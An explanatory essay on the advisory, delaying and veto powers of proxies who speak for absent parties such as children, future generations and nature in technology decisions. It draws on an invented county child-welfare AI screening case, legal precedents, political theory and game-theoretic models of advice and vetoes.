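# Advisory and Veto Powers for Those Who Speak for Absent Parties in Technology Decisions

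## Who the absent parties are and what powers their proxies can hold

Many decisions about technology affect absent parties, meaning anyone or anything that cannot take part in the decision or is kept out of it. In law and politics, a long-standing response is to appoint a proxy, a person or body that puts the absent party's interests forward, such as a guardian for a child or an ombudsman for people not yet born. The decision-maker is the government, court, company or agency that the proxy tries to influence. Some proxies may only offer an opinion, and a few can stop a decision outright.

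In an invented case, a county welfare agency receives several hundred phone reports of suspected child neglect every week, and its staff must choose which families to visit. A vendor offers an AI system that reads the county's records on each family and gives every report a risk score. The agency has to decide whether to deploy it. The children have the most at stake, since a score that is too low may leave a child in danger and one that is too high may send investigators into a home where nothing is wrong. None of the children will be present when the agency decides. The county has appointed a children's advocate to speak for them, and the advocate objects to one feature: the system counts earlier investigations against a family even when those investigations found nothing.

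Agencies already use such tools. According to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a sharply critical article, New York City's child welfare agency has scored families by algorithm since 2018 and now runs six algorithms. The original counts past investigations that ended with no finding of abuse or neglect. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also has a family screening tool, which *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) treats as a test of what continuous external audit can achieve.

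### Why a party is absent

In civil law's older and narrower sense, the absent are people who have left home or cannot be traced, and whose family or business still needs looking after. *Representing the Absent* (Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati 2023) extends the term to everyone who is not there now, on the ground that a person can be missing and still have a stake. In the same volume, the political theorist Stipe Odak divides the absent into past, present and future. The reason for a party's absence matters more than its timing when deciding what powers a proxy should have, because the reason determines whether the party needs a proxy at all.

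The unborn are absent because they do not exist yet, so nobody can consult them or check a proxy's account of their wishes. In the screening case, they include every child born while the county is still using the system.

Young children and severely incapacitated adults do exist, but they cannot speak or judge for themselves as the decision requires. Legal incapacity is easy to confuse with actual inability. A researcher on social welfare algorithms told Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, that children are stakeholders without agency because "by law they're not capable of making decisions". That is true of both a four-year-old and a fifteen-year-old who has lived in three foster homes, but the fifteen-year-old could give the agency a good deal of evidence that a proxy who never asks would miss.

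Animals, rivers and ecosystems will never be able to argue a case, even with help, but some legal systems have given them a spokesperson. Odak cites a 2017 New Zealand law that made the Whanganui River a legal person and created a two-person office to act in its name. Lawrence (2022) compares the arguments for representing nature with those for representing future people and concludes that they support each other, although they seem at first to rest on contradictory values.

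Other absent parties can speak for themselves but are shut out. They include Indigenous peoples and would include many parents in the screening case. Article 18 of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) provides for Indigenous peoples' participation through representatives they choose by their own procedures. A consent right, meaning a veto that the affected group itself holds, fits their situation. The declaration's wording on free, prior and informed consent supports such a right but does not fully settle how far it reaches.

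Odak's category of the "present absent" groups together several of these cases. It covers small children, exiles, animals and the Adibashi, an Indigenous people of Bangladesh, but these groups need different remedies. A four-year-old could not usefully serve on the agency's board, but the agency could give a parent a seat now, and appointing an outsider to speak for that parent would be a poor substitute.

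### What makes a spokesperson a proxy

An institutional proxy speaks for an absent party with official backing. *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024) defines it as a staffed public office or body with regular access to government or parliament, whose function is to bring the construed interests of future generations into political decisions across policy areas. The interests are "construed" because nobody can ask future people what they want, so the office can represent only its own account of their interests.

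The definition excludes a body that meets ministers once a year, because it lacks regular access. It also excludes a post that exists in law but is vacant, and an office that would put present voters' interests first whenever they conflict with those of the absent party. Under this definition, recognition by the government or parliament is enough to make someone a proxy, whether or not the people represented had any say.

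A children's advocate attached to one county agency would fall outside Rose's wording, since the advocate deals with a single policy area and has no access to a legislature. But the advocate would still have the core features of a recognised office, regular access to the agency, and a duty to put forward interests that somebody has to interpret. Much of what AI developers call representation has none of these. Delgado and colleagues describe an education project in which teachers role-played as children, and a company that used its own employees to represent the groups it was designing for. Such stand-ins may well be informative, but the project team picks them, decides what to ask them and can stop consulting them at any time.

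### The powers in order of strength

Suppose the advocate has raised the objection about past investigations. The power the county gave the advocate determines what the agency may do next.

| Power | What the advocate may do | What the agency may still do after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory power | Be heard before the agency decides | Deploy the system unchanged and give no explanation |
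| Duty to answer | Make a recommendation that the agency must either follow or publicly give reasons for rejecting | Deploy unchanged once it has published its reasons |
| Standing | Bring a case, or be a party to one, before a court or tribunal | Deploy, unless the court orders a halt or finds the decision unlawful |
| Delaying (or suspensive) veto | Hold up the decision for a time, but not for good | Wait, then deploy unchanged |
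| Veto | Stop the decision unless a named authority overrides the refusal | Ask that authority for an override, redesign the system and try again, or drop it |
| Binding decision | Settle whether the agency deploys the system, and on what terms | Comply, or challenge the ruling in court where the law allows |

Public bodies already have something close to a duty to answer proxies for children. Under the *Children's Commissioner* part of England's Children Act 2004, the Commissioner may require a public body to state in writing what it has done, or proposes to do, about a recommendation. *The Children's Commissioner for Wales Regulations 2001* allow the Welsh commissioner to demand a reply within three months. The English provision falls somewhat short of the full power because it covers action but not reasons, so an agency that replied "we propose to do nothing" would arguably have complied.

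Standing is hard to rank because a court generally asks whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was good for children. If a statute required the county to test the system for bias and the county skipped the test, an advocate with standing could force it to start again. But if no law forbids counting baseless investigations, the advocate has no case. A delaying veto requires no legal argument. Rose groups rights of action, delaying vetoes and compulsory written answers as "hard-power" instruments because each prevents the decision-maker from ignoring the proxy. That grouping is probably safer than an exact ranking of the three.

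Vetoing the AI system leaves the children with the existing method, in which tired staff sort phone reports by hand. If the system would have caught cases that staff miss, the veto leaves some children worse off. A veto also doesn't let the advocate order the agency to delete the offending variable, although the advocate may win the deletion by offering to drop the objection in return. An advocate with the power to make binding decisions could order the deletion directly, but would then be the decision-maker, and the children would again have no one to argue their side to the person in charge.

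### Why powers with the same name differ

Two counties might each give their proxy a "veto" and mean very different things by it. The meaning depends on who may override the proxy, what happens if the proxy is silent, when the proxy enters the process, and what information it may demand.

An advocate whose veto the agency's own director can set aside with a signature has little more than a right to be heard. If an override takes a two-thirds vote of the county board in open session, the agency will want to settle with the advocate first. The interests of whoever can override the veto matter as much as the voting rule. A board that has already budgeted for the savings from the AI system has a financial reason to override.

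A 1980 ruling by the European Court of Justice turned the European Parliament's purely advisory power into a power to delay, changing the balance between the institutions of the European Community. In March 1979 the European Commission proposed a regulation on isoglucose, a sweetener made from cereals. The Council of Ministers had to consult Parliament, whose opinion did not bind it, and asked for a reply by April. Parliament took up the matter in May, sent the report back to committee and then broke for elections. The Council adopted the regulation on 25 June without an opinion. *Isoglucose case*, in the Penguin Companion to European Union, recounts that a company subject to the new production quotas sued and the Court held the regulation void. The Council had to receive Parliament's opinion before adopting the regulation, not just ask for it.

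Parliament took advantage of this in 1981 by changing its rules so that it could withhold its final vote until the Commission had taken a view on its amendments. The Council could depart from a Commission proposal only unanimously, so any amendment that the Commission accepted became much harder to override. But the leverage was significant only when the Council was short of time, and the Court found that Parliament had acted unreasonably when it twice declined to give an opinion on a trade regulation that had to be in force by the end of 1993.

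The county should write down how it treats an advocate's silence. If silence counts as agreement after thirty days, the agency can get that agreement by sending the file when the advocate's office is too overwhelmed to respond, but if silence blocks deployment indefinitely, an advocate with no staff can veto a deployment without intending to.

What an advocate can object to depends on when they join the process. Rose uses the standard stages of the policy process: setting the agenda, formulating a policy, adopting it, implementing it and evaluating it. An advocate who arrives before the county invites bids can argue for hiring more caseworkers instead of buying software. After the contract is signed, they can argue only about which variables to use and what score should trigger a visit. AI projects mostly bring people in late. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI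 projects and found none that let participants rule out AI as the solution. In interviews, practitioners said that discussion often covered how to deploy a system but not whether to. The review may have missed such cases because it sampled papers describing the design of an AI system, which were unlikely to include projects whose participants had talked the team out of building one. Still, of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 engaged with them only once. The best evidence of harm appears only after launch, so an advocate with one chance to object must choose between objecting early, when they have more influence, and objecting later, when they know more.

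New York illustrates why proxies need access to unpublished information. City law requires yearly disclosures about AI, but Defector reports that they do not describe in detail the training data or how caseworkers use the algorithms. An investigation by the news outlet The Markup revealed the original model's 279 variables in 2025, seven years after scoring began. The agency's internal audit had found substantial variation between racial and ethnic groups. An advocate limited to published documents would have struggled to frame the objection about past investigations, let alone prove it.

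The agency says public oversight is unnecessary because the algorithms only rank cases for staff to review. The strength of that argument depends on what staff do with the ranking. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. This gives some support to agencies that describe their tools as advisory. It also suggests that advocates should look hardest at families with extreme scores. Advocates could not learn this from the model's documentation alone, so a useful right to information would have to cover case discussions as well as code.

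### Power on paper and influence in practice

A list of legal powers can overstate what a proxy can do. Northern Ireland's commissioner for children and young people has an express statutory power to bring legal proceedings about children's rights and welfare. When the commissioner tried to use it, the High Court held that only a "victim" could bring a challenge based on human rights and that the commissioner was not one, as the commissioner's office explains (NICCY, 2025). The commissioner could still use the power for other kinds of argument, but it was close to useless for human rights arguments, the kind most likely to matter to a children's commissioner.

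The list can also understate a proxy's power. Anyone reading the treaty in 1979 would have classed the European Parliament's role in the isoglucose affair as purely advisory.

Rose, who identified 25 proxies for future generations, scores only their formal capacity, by adding up their instruments, their access to policy stages and branches of government, and the strength of their legal basis. The score is a rough measure of what a proxy may do, and it leaves out budget and staff for want of comparable data. Measuring influence requires a different kind of record. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* suggests judging whether human oversight of an algorithm is merely nominal by how often reviewers are documented as rejecting its recommendations. The county could likewise count how often the agency changed course after the advocate objected. That count would miss cases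 where the agency expected a serious objection and abandoned a bad system before the advocate saw it, so it could be zero even in the advocate's most effective year.

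## Whether a proxy can legitimately speak for those who never chose it

In the invented county, the children's advocate got the job from the county board. No child voted for the advocate, no child can dismiss the advocate, and some of the children whom the screening system will score do not exist yet. If the agency's director asks why this person's objection should carry any weight, the usual argument runs like this:

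1. When a decision affects someone's interests, those interests should count in making it.
2. Some of those affected cannot voice their interests.
3. Somebody else can know those interests well enough to voice them.
4. So a proxy should have some power over the decision.

Infants and the unborn plainly cannot speak for themselves, but the parents can, and they could authorise their own spokesperson. Everything else in the argument is open to dispute, including whether the conclusion follows, since the county could count the children's interests without giving any particular official the power to enforce them.

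### Whether being affected earns a say

The argument starts from a cautious version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law and credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but he also saw problems with it. A resident with a stake in the city's schools but not its zoning could vote only on the schools. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because those elections mattered so much to his country.

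Most of these oddities come from assuming that a say must be a vote. Fung and Gray also count speaking at a council meeting as having a say, and even a legal duty on officials to review how a decision will affect people who aren't present. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, restricts the principle to essential interests, meaning a person's chances to develop their abilities and govern their own life. The more a decision affects those interests, the stronger the person's claim to influence it. On this reading, a child whom investigators may remove from home has a far stronger claim than a taxpayer who resents the cost of the software.

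Some theorists accept the all-affected principle but deny that it has much to do with democracy. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, classes it as a principle of justice, whereas democracy is about self-government. If so, the unborn can claim fair treatment from whoever governs, but no share in governing. The main alternative, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom a law binds. Robert Goodin's *Proximity Principle Adieu* warns that this principle too would enlarge the electorate far beyond today's.

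It may even include the unborn after all. Thompson (2010) points out in *Representing future generations* that future citizens will have to live under laws they had no voice in making. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, summarises the political theorist Ludvig Beckman's answer that each generation can change the laws it inherits, so earlier decisions do not affect it in the legal sense. That answer works well for a tax rate, but not for spent resources or a damaged atmosphere, which are among Thompson's examples and which no later parliament can undo by changing the law.

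*Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* also tries to derive concern for the unborn from democracy itself. It treats taking turns at governing as a key part of democracy, so that anyone who accepts the system has agreed in principle to let later generations govern. This is a good reason to leave those generations something to govern, but a weaker reason to give their proxy a seat now.

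How much power a proxy can claim depends on whether its role rests on justice or on democracy. On the justice view, Zwarthoed explains, the proxy is a means to a fair outcome. If an advisory commission secures that outcome, advice is enough, and if an office costs more than it achieves, the government should drop it. On the democratic view, the unborn are owed a share of power whatever the outcome, possibly including seats in the legislature. But future people vastly outnumber the living, so allocating power by population would leave the living in a permanent minority. Zwarthoed mentions a veto as one way to limit the living majority without such an allocation. The justice view is easier to defend, but under it the case for a strong proxy depends on evidence that strong proxies work.

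### Whether the unborn have interests to represent

Suppose a country must choose between running down its natural resources and conserving them. The choice changes jobs, incomes and where people live, and so who has children with whom and when. After a century, the people alive would be different individuals under each policy. If a woman born into the depleted country has a life worth living, she arguably cannot say that depletion made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed.

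Meijers writes in an encyclopaedia article on justice between generations that future people have no fixed identity, so it is often impossible to harm them in the comparative sense. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Zwarthoed notes that whichever policy a proxy votes for, the proxy will turn out to have spoken for the people who then come to exist.

Rose (2019), in *Non-identity*, replies that proxies never represent the interests of particular individuals. They can put forward only general interests that anyone living later would plausibly have, and governments mostly treat living citizens in the same aggregated way. A landlord, for example, can make the wiring safe for the next tenant without knowing who that will be. This reply defends the proxy's role better than it defends the premise as worded. If "affects" means "makes worse off than they would otherwise have been",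 many decisions do not affect the unborn. The premise survives if a decision counts as affecting whoever ends up living with its results, which is how most people understand the word. The problem does not arise for a four-year-old already in the county's records.

Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, objects on different grounds that a political representative owes duties to someone, and future people do not yet exist to be owed them, so the proxies bind themselves to a party they have invented. Campos wants governments to represent children properly instead, since children have interests now that they will later share with people not yet born. Representing children is probably enough for a system that the county will replace in ten years, but it offers less to people born in 2200. The objection also applies more to the title of representative than to the work, since an official can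 warn that a waste store will leak in 2150 without claiming to represent anyone.

### Whether anyone can know what the absent want

A proxy can argue for what it judges good for the absent party (the best-interests standard) or for what that party would have chosen (substituted judgment). A relative deciding for an unconscious patient can draw on years of the patient's remarks and habits, and researchers can test relatives' guesses against what patients say for themselves. A proxy for the unborn has no remarks or habits to draw on, and nobody can test its guesses this way.

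The basic needs of future people are fairly predictable. Thompson doubts that anyone can know whether distant generations will want national parks, but thinks it safe to assume that they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. Disagreement among future people is harder to deal with than ignorance about them. They will be rich and poor, devout and secular, and a policy that suits some will hurt others. Shlomo Shoham, Israel's only commissioner for future generations, faced this problem. Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, recounts that people repeatedly asked Shoham where the authority to speak for the unborn came from, and that some religious politicians suspected a secular bias.

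Shoham answered that the aim was to leave future generations the widest possible range of choices. Smith thinks this evades the problem, because people who disagree about the good life also disagree about which choices are worth keeping open. Smith finds an appeal to basic needs little better, because it does not settle who should bear the burden of meeting them.

Thompson's solution is to give the proxy a narrower job. The living should act as trustees of the democratic process, making sure that later citizens keep competent control over their own collective decisions, and should mostly leave the content of those decisions to them. In the screening case, such a trustee would pay more attention to a contract that tied the county to one vendor for twenty years than to which variables the system uses. This role leaves out much of what people want proxies to do, but a proxy can perform it without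 guessing the religion of the people it represents.

### Choosing a proxy whom the absent would accept

Even a well-informed proxy may be lazy or self-serving. Voters can remove a bad representative, and living people can at least object in public when someone misdescribes their interests. Setälä stresses that the unborn can do neither. The usual response is to choose the proxy more carefully. Zwarthoed borrows a "selection model" from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, which puts the effort into finding someone whose motives are already right, as parents do when hiring a nanny, and much less into supervising them afterwards.

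In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams propose a test for choosing a legitimate representative. They begin with the theorist Michael Saward's idea that a claim to represent people succeeds only if those people accept it. The unborn cannot accept anything, so Byskov and Hyams substitute a hypothetical acceptance criterion, under which a legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future generations in a way that they could reasonably be expected to approve if they were able to. The model is the medical proxy, who has to ask what the patient would have agreed to rather than consent to whatever treatment the proxy likes.

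Since any candidate could claim the approval of the unborn, Byskov and Hyams derive two requirements that a selection panel could check. First, the representative must have lived with the harms of climate change, or with hazards that it will worsen, because scientific advisers cannot easily supply knowledge of what a failed harvest is like. Second, the representative must be motivated to speak fairly for future people. Because motives are easy to fake, Byskov and Hyams rely on psychological research which finds that similar experience tends to produce empathy, and that empathy tends to make people willing to help. They conclude that communities already harmed by climate change meet both requirements and are the best representatives of future generations on climate policy. By the same reasoning, the county might appoint an adult who, as a child, was investigated by the county or placed in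 foster care.

The experience requirement is persuasive up to a point. Someone who has lost a home to a flood will notice things about evacuation and insurance that a civil servant would miss, though flood victims in the 2020s know little about life in 2150. The motivational argument is weaker. Setälä cites research suggesting that we rarely feel empathy for abstract, statistical people, and the unborn are especially abstract. Shared experience may therefore produce less concern for them than for a neighbour.

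Byskov and Hyams consider the risk that harmed communities would favour short-term relief, such as sea defences paid for with debt that later generations must repay. They reply that many policies, such as reducing inequality, help both present and future victims. But they rely on empathy alone when the two groups' interests conflict, which is when a proxy matters most.

They also deny that the criterion would let the future dominate the present. It determines who speaks for the unborn, and the institution's design should set the balance between generations. So the criterion can help a county choose its advocate, but not decide whether to give that advocate a veto.

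### Borrowing legitimacy from citizens' panels

Smith asks why living citizens should trust an office that nobody elected. The legal part of the answer is that such an office has what the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon calls derivative legitimacy: an elected legislature created it to correct a known weakness of its own, and can revoke its powers. That distinguishes it from a council of guardians above politics. It also leaves the office vulnerable, because its constituents do not yet exist and so cannot defend it. Governments that tire of a strong office can abolish or weaken it, as those in Israel and Hungary did.

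Smith therefore proposes building citizens' panels into the office's work. The office would choose ordinary people by lot, usually with quotas for age, education, ethnicity and the like, and give them time to question experts and deliberate with help from trained facilitators. A varied group is more likely than one commissioner to notice that future people will disagree, and random selection makes it harder for organised interests to fill the panels with their supporters. The panels could judge complaints or help decide which issues the office takes up.

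Citizens' bodies could also have real influence over decisions. Smith describes Polish mayors who have committed to carrying out any recommendation that more than 80 per cent of a citizens' assembly supports, and who keep discretion when support is between 50 and 80 per cent. By contrast, the Citizens Council at NICE, the British body that advises on health treatments, helped set priorities but had rather limited influence.

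The difficulty is that the panel's members are alive too. Zwarthoed discusses the Münchhausen problem, named after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If the living care too little about the future, they will represent it poorly, and if they care enough, it needs no proxy. Zwarthoed replies that taking part can change what people care about. Setälä is more guarded and separates misrepresentation, which means getting future interests wrong, from negligence, which means failing to consider them properly. Policymakers are negligent if they leave those interests off the agenda, never look into the long-term consequences, or knowingly set the interests aside. Deliberation should reduce misrepresentation, since participants correct one another's errors, but it may do little about negligence when nearly all of them would have to make sacrifices.

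Setälä describes one remedy from Hara and colleagues, who asked half the participants in a deliberation to play the part of future people and dressed them for the role. The exercise changed the group's policy priorities and brought out trade-offs between generations. This is encouraging, but people who change their priorities during an exercise may still not accept a higher tax bill.

Byskov and Hyams address the absent party's complaint that "you are nothing like us", and Smith addresses the living citizen's complaint that "nobody asked me". A panel that deliberately recruited extra members from harmed communities would partly meet both complaints, but the unborn still could not have authorised it. *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* reaches about the right conclusion, which is that including future generations through a proxy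 may be feasible, but they cannot have the power to determine the rules under which anyone governs, including the rules for their own proxy.

### Whether more power needs a stronger mandate

An adviser who misjudges the interests of the unborn wastes some of the agency's time, but the agency can check the advice and ignore it, so a statute and a sensible appointment process probably give the adviser enough of a mandate. If an advocate with a veto makes the same mistake, the agency cannot correct it, and living families suffer the consequences. A veto therefore needs another check in place of the agency's own review, such as a citizens' panel, a published test for refusals or an elected body that can override it.

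A proxy with more power should therefore have a stronger mandate, and a veto that the elected board can easily override needs less justification than one it can't. Tremmel (2021), in *Four Branches Model of Government*, would let offices for future generations initiate laws but not delay or prevent them, and argues that this secures the offices' democratic legitimacy. The reasoning is attractive because elected members would still vote on every proposal. But if the children's advocate could only propose deleting a variable, the advocate could not keep the system switched off while the board considered the proposal.

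Defenders of strong proxies have a good reply to the charge that nobody authorised these proxies. No unborn person authorised the parliament or the county board either, yet both make decisions that the unborn will have to live with. If a missing mandate from the unborn disqualified the proxy, it would also disqualify the legislature. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, argues that the living will always affect future people, whose full self-determination is therefore impossible, and recommends "reflective paternalism" towards them.

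A proxy can reply that the legislature has no mandate from the unborn either. This answers anyone who says that only the unborn could appoint someone to speak for them, but it is a weaker defense of a veto, because a veto also constrains the living, who did elect the legislature. They can fairly ask what entitles the proxy to stop them, and the reply doesn't answer that. A threat of grave and irreversible harm might justify a veto, since a later election could not undo the harm. That would support a narrow veto over such harms, with a workable override. On other matters, the proxy would have to rely on argument.

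### Using a language model as the proxy

A proxy that is not a person might seem to avoid some of these difficulties. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) proposes that generative AI systems voice the interests of future people and of nature when groups make decisions. It separates a right to voice from a right to decide. A system with neither right could draw up an agenda that reserves time for absent parties. One with only a right to voice could model how a new suburb would affect local wildlife and recommend changes. One with only a right to decide might divide a conservation budget among projects, and one with both could argue and vote on a wildlife board.

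The proposal would help most when long-term effects are neglected because nobody looked for them. An advocate's office with three staff cannot read every file, but a model could check all of them for such effects. It could also draft several conflicting accounts of what future people might want, which would be more honest than presenting a single account with confidence.

An AI model that speaks for the unborn would not have a mandate from them. Living people choose the model, write its instructions and decide which rights it gets, a task that Scheuermann and Aristidou give to stakeholders and subject experts. The model learns from what people have written so far, so its account of the unborn is a guess by the living. A better model would not change that, because there is nobody to check the guess against. The model also lacks the lived experience that Byskov and Hyams require. Scheuermann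 and Aristidou accept that such a system does not inherently grasp the experiences it imitates, and they ask for expert review of its output, disclosure of its training data and better-informed users. They also say that giving it decision rights raises serious questions about moral and legal responsibility.

If the county used a model to represent the children's interests in its screening decision, it would also need to ask who supplied the model. A vendor that sold the county both the screening system and the model used to critique it would have a stake in how strong the criticism was.

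## How advice and a veto change a decision-maker's choice

Even an advocate whom everyone accepts as the children's spokesperson may not change the agency's plans. The agency has its own aims and budget, and needs a reason to change them. Advice gives it a reason if the advocate knows something the agency doesn't. A veto gives it a reason even if the advocate has nothing new to tell it, because the agency needs the advocate's agreement. Economists have modelled both situations, and some of their results are not obvious from the legal powers alone.

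### Advice as cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, nobody can check it and the receiver can ignore it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a receiver can learn from such messages. In their model, the sender knows a fact that matters to both sides and the receiver makes the decision. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the fact lies in, unless the two sides' aims coincide. The intervals become fewer as the aims move apart.

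The standard "uniform-quadratic" case can be worked by hand. Suppose the right amount of caution for the screening system is a number t between 0 (deploy as it is) and 1 (leave it switched off). The advocate has studied the system and knows t, while the agency knows only that every value is equally likely. The agency chooses a level of caution a and loses (a − t)², so it wants a to equal t. The advocate loses (a − t − b)², where b is a small positive bias, so it wants a to equal t + b.

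If the agency believed exact reports, the advocate would report t + b. The agency would learn to subtract b, the advocate would then add more, and exact reports would stop meaning anything. A vaguer report can survive. Let the advocate say "low" when t is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low" the agency chooses the middle of that interval, c/2, and on hearing "high" it chooses (1 + c)/2. An advocate who finds t exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, so the advocate's preferred action, c + b, has to lie halfway between the agency's two responses:

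c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

The cutoff is above zero only if the bias b is less than ¼ of the range. At ¼ or more, no cutoff works, and the agency does best to ignore the advocate and choose ½ every time. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the general thresholds, under which three intervals require a bias below 1/12 and four require a bias below 1/24.

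With a bias of ⅛, the cutoff is ¼. "Low" then narrows t to a quarter of its range, and "high" narrows it to the other three-quarters. So a cautious advocate gives more precise information when reassuring the agency than when raising the alarm. Even so, this two-word code cuts the agency's expected squared error by more than half, from 0.083 to 0.036.

Bias hurts the advocate too. In this case both sides would prefer, before anyone knows t, the equilibrium in which the most information passes. This complicates the case for appointing someone who has lived through a foster placement. That person may know far more than a civil servant, but if officials believe that they will always ask for more caution, their knowledge is harder to pass on. Even an advocate whose aims are close to the agency's may be ignored. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey with the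 same title as the original paper, note that there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver responds to every message in the same way. An agency that expects empty advice will ignore it, and an advocate who expects to be ignored has no reason to prepare the advice carefully.

People in laboratory experiments reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, showed senders one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and had them send a message to a receiver, who earned most by matching the number. Senders earned most if the receiver chose a higher number than the true one. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information as the gap in aims widened. But with a gap of 4, where the theory predicts that they convey none, the message "5" was still informative. The true number averaged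 3.25 after that message, while a receiver who had learned nothing would have expected 5. Some senders always told the truth and some receivers always believed them, and this persisted through 31 rounds of play. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found that most of the truth-telling was a sensible response to what senders believed about receivers. If so, an advocate who comes to think that officials discount everything may stop being candid.

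Language models disclose even more. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as senders, with biases of up to 0.12. The seven whose output was usable enough to pool typically reported the true number plus their bias, which a receiver who knows the bias can subtract. They revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a model to act as the proxy. But the largest bias tested was well below ¼, and the reasoning models could be strategically vague once told how many intervals to use.

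A proxy can also escape the problem by bringing evidence that the agency can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. An advocate who can show the agency its own audit results does not need the agency's trust. Access to the files may therefore help a proxy with only advisory power more than extra time at the hearing would.

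### Why an unused veto still moves the outcome

Suppose everyone agrees on the facts, but the developer and the proxy want different things. The extent of a deployment runs from 0 (none) to 10 (every feature in every office). The developer wants 10, and the agency will go along with whatever the developer proposes. The proxy wants 3 and judges every outcome by its distance from 3. A deployment of 6 is therefore as good to the proxy as none, and the proxy will accept anything from 0 to 6.

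If the proxy can only advise, the developer hears the advice and still deploys 10. If the proxy has a veto, the developer proposes 6 and the proxy agrees, assuming it accepts when indifferent. The veto changes the outcome by four points without being used, so a record of refusals would not show its effect.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) developed this reasoning for local referendums on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a single figure, and if voters reject it, spending is set at a fall-back level prescribed by law. The official therefore proposes the largest figure that a majority prefers to the fall-back. Romer and Rosenthal called this official the agenda setter. The power to make the only offer is a large advantage. In the deployment example, the developer takes the entire gain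 from agreement, since the proxy is no better off at 6 than at 0. If the proxy could make the final offer instead, it would propose 3, and the developer would accept because it prefers 3 to 0.

If a veto means no deployment, the developer can get twice the level the proxy prefers, up to the full 10. A proxy who prefers 1 limits the developer to 2, and a proxy who prefers 5 or more makes no difference. A proxy who prefers 0 rejects anything above 0, so nothing is deployed. Who holds the veto can therefore matter as much as the veto itself. Giving it to someone who opposes the technology on principle is close to banning the technology, at least until somebody overrides the refusal. If someone can override the proxy, the limit depends on what that person or body will accept. For example, if a county board has this power and prefers 8 to nothing, the developer can propose 8 and wait for the board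 to override the proxy's refusal.

A worse fall-back can lead voters to approve more spending, a result Romer and Rosenthal found paradoxical. In one of their examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, because refusing leaves them with the old one. In some cases, every voter would have preferred a cheaper bridge to the one they approve. Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test in Oregon, where the fall-back for a school budget depended on the district's spending in 1916. Their model implies that, other things equal, districts with a low 1916 base should later spend more, because their schools would have little or no money if voters rejected the budget.

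The same logic applies to the proxy. If the county already runs a limited system at 2 on the scale, the proxy will accept no more than 4. But if the agency has dismissed the staff who used to sort reports by hand, a refusal leaves children worse off than before, and the proxy may have to accept more than 6. The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model cannot change the fall-back because the law fixes it, but an agency often can, which lets it get around a veto without breaking any rule.

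The model also assumes that the setter knows exactly what the other side will accept and that there is only one vote. If a developer wrongly expects the proxy to accept a proposal, the proxy will veto it. If there are several votes, a proxy might also refuse 6 to gain a reputation for insisting on 4. A few vetoes are therefore consistent with the theory, but a long run of them suggests that the two sides cannot predict each other's decisions or that the proxy will accept almost nothing.

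### When an objection should stop a deployment

So far we have assumed that the proxy knows what is good for the absent party. Real proxies make mistakes, and the value of their powers depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm their mistakes do.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed deployments are harmful. The proxy objects to 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, which makes 80 justified objections and 180 mistaken ones. The proxy is fairly discerning, but because harmless deployments are so much more common, an objection raises the probability that a deployment is harmful from 10 per cent to only 80/260, or about 31 per cent.

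An agency may still be right to act on an objection even when there is a 0.69 chance that the system is harmless. Suppose deploying a harmless system gains 10 and deploying a harmful one loses 50. Going ahead after an objection is then worth 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 50, or about −8.5, and stopping is worth 0. If a delay loses 1 and reveals whether the system is harmful, the agency can deploy only the harmless systems, so the delay is worth 0.69 × 10 − 1, or about +5.9.

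If a harmful deployment loses only 15, going ahead after an objection is worth about +2.3, and a veto would forgo that gain. Going ahead after an objection breaks even when the loss is 22.5. The table applies each rule to all 1,000 deployments, including those to which the proxy does not object, and gives the average value per deployment.

| What happens after an objection | Harm costs 50 | Harm costs 15 |
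|---|---|---|
| The agency ignores it | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| The objection stops the deployment | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| A delay reveals the truth, and the agency acts on it | 7.7 | 8.4 |
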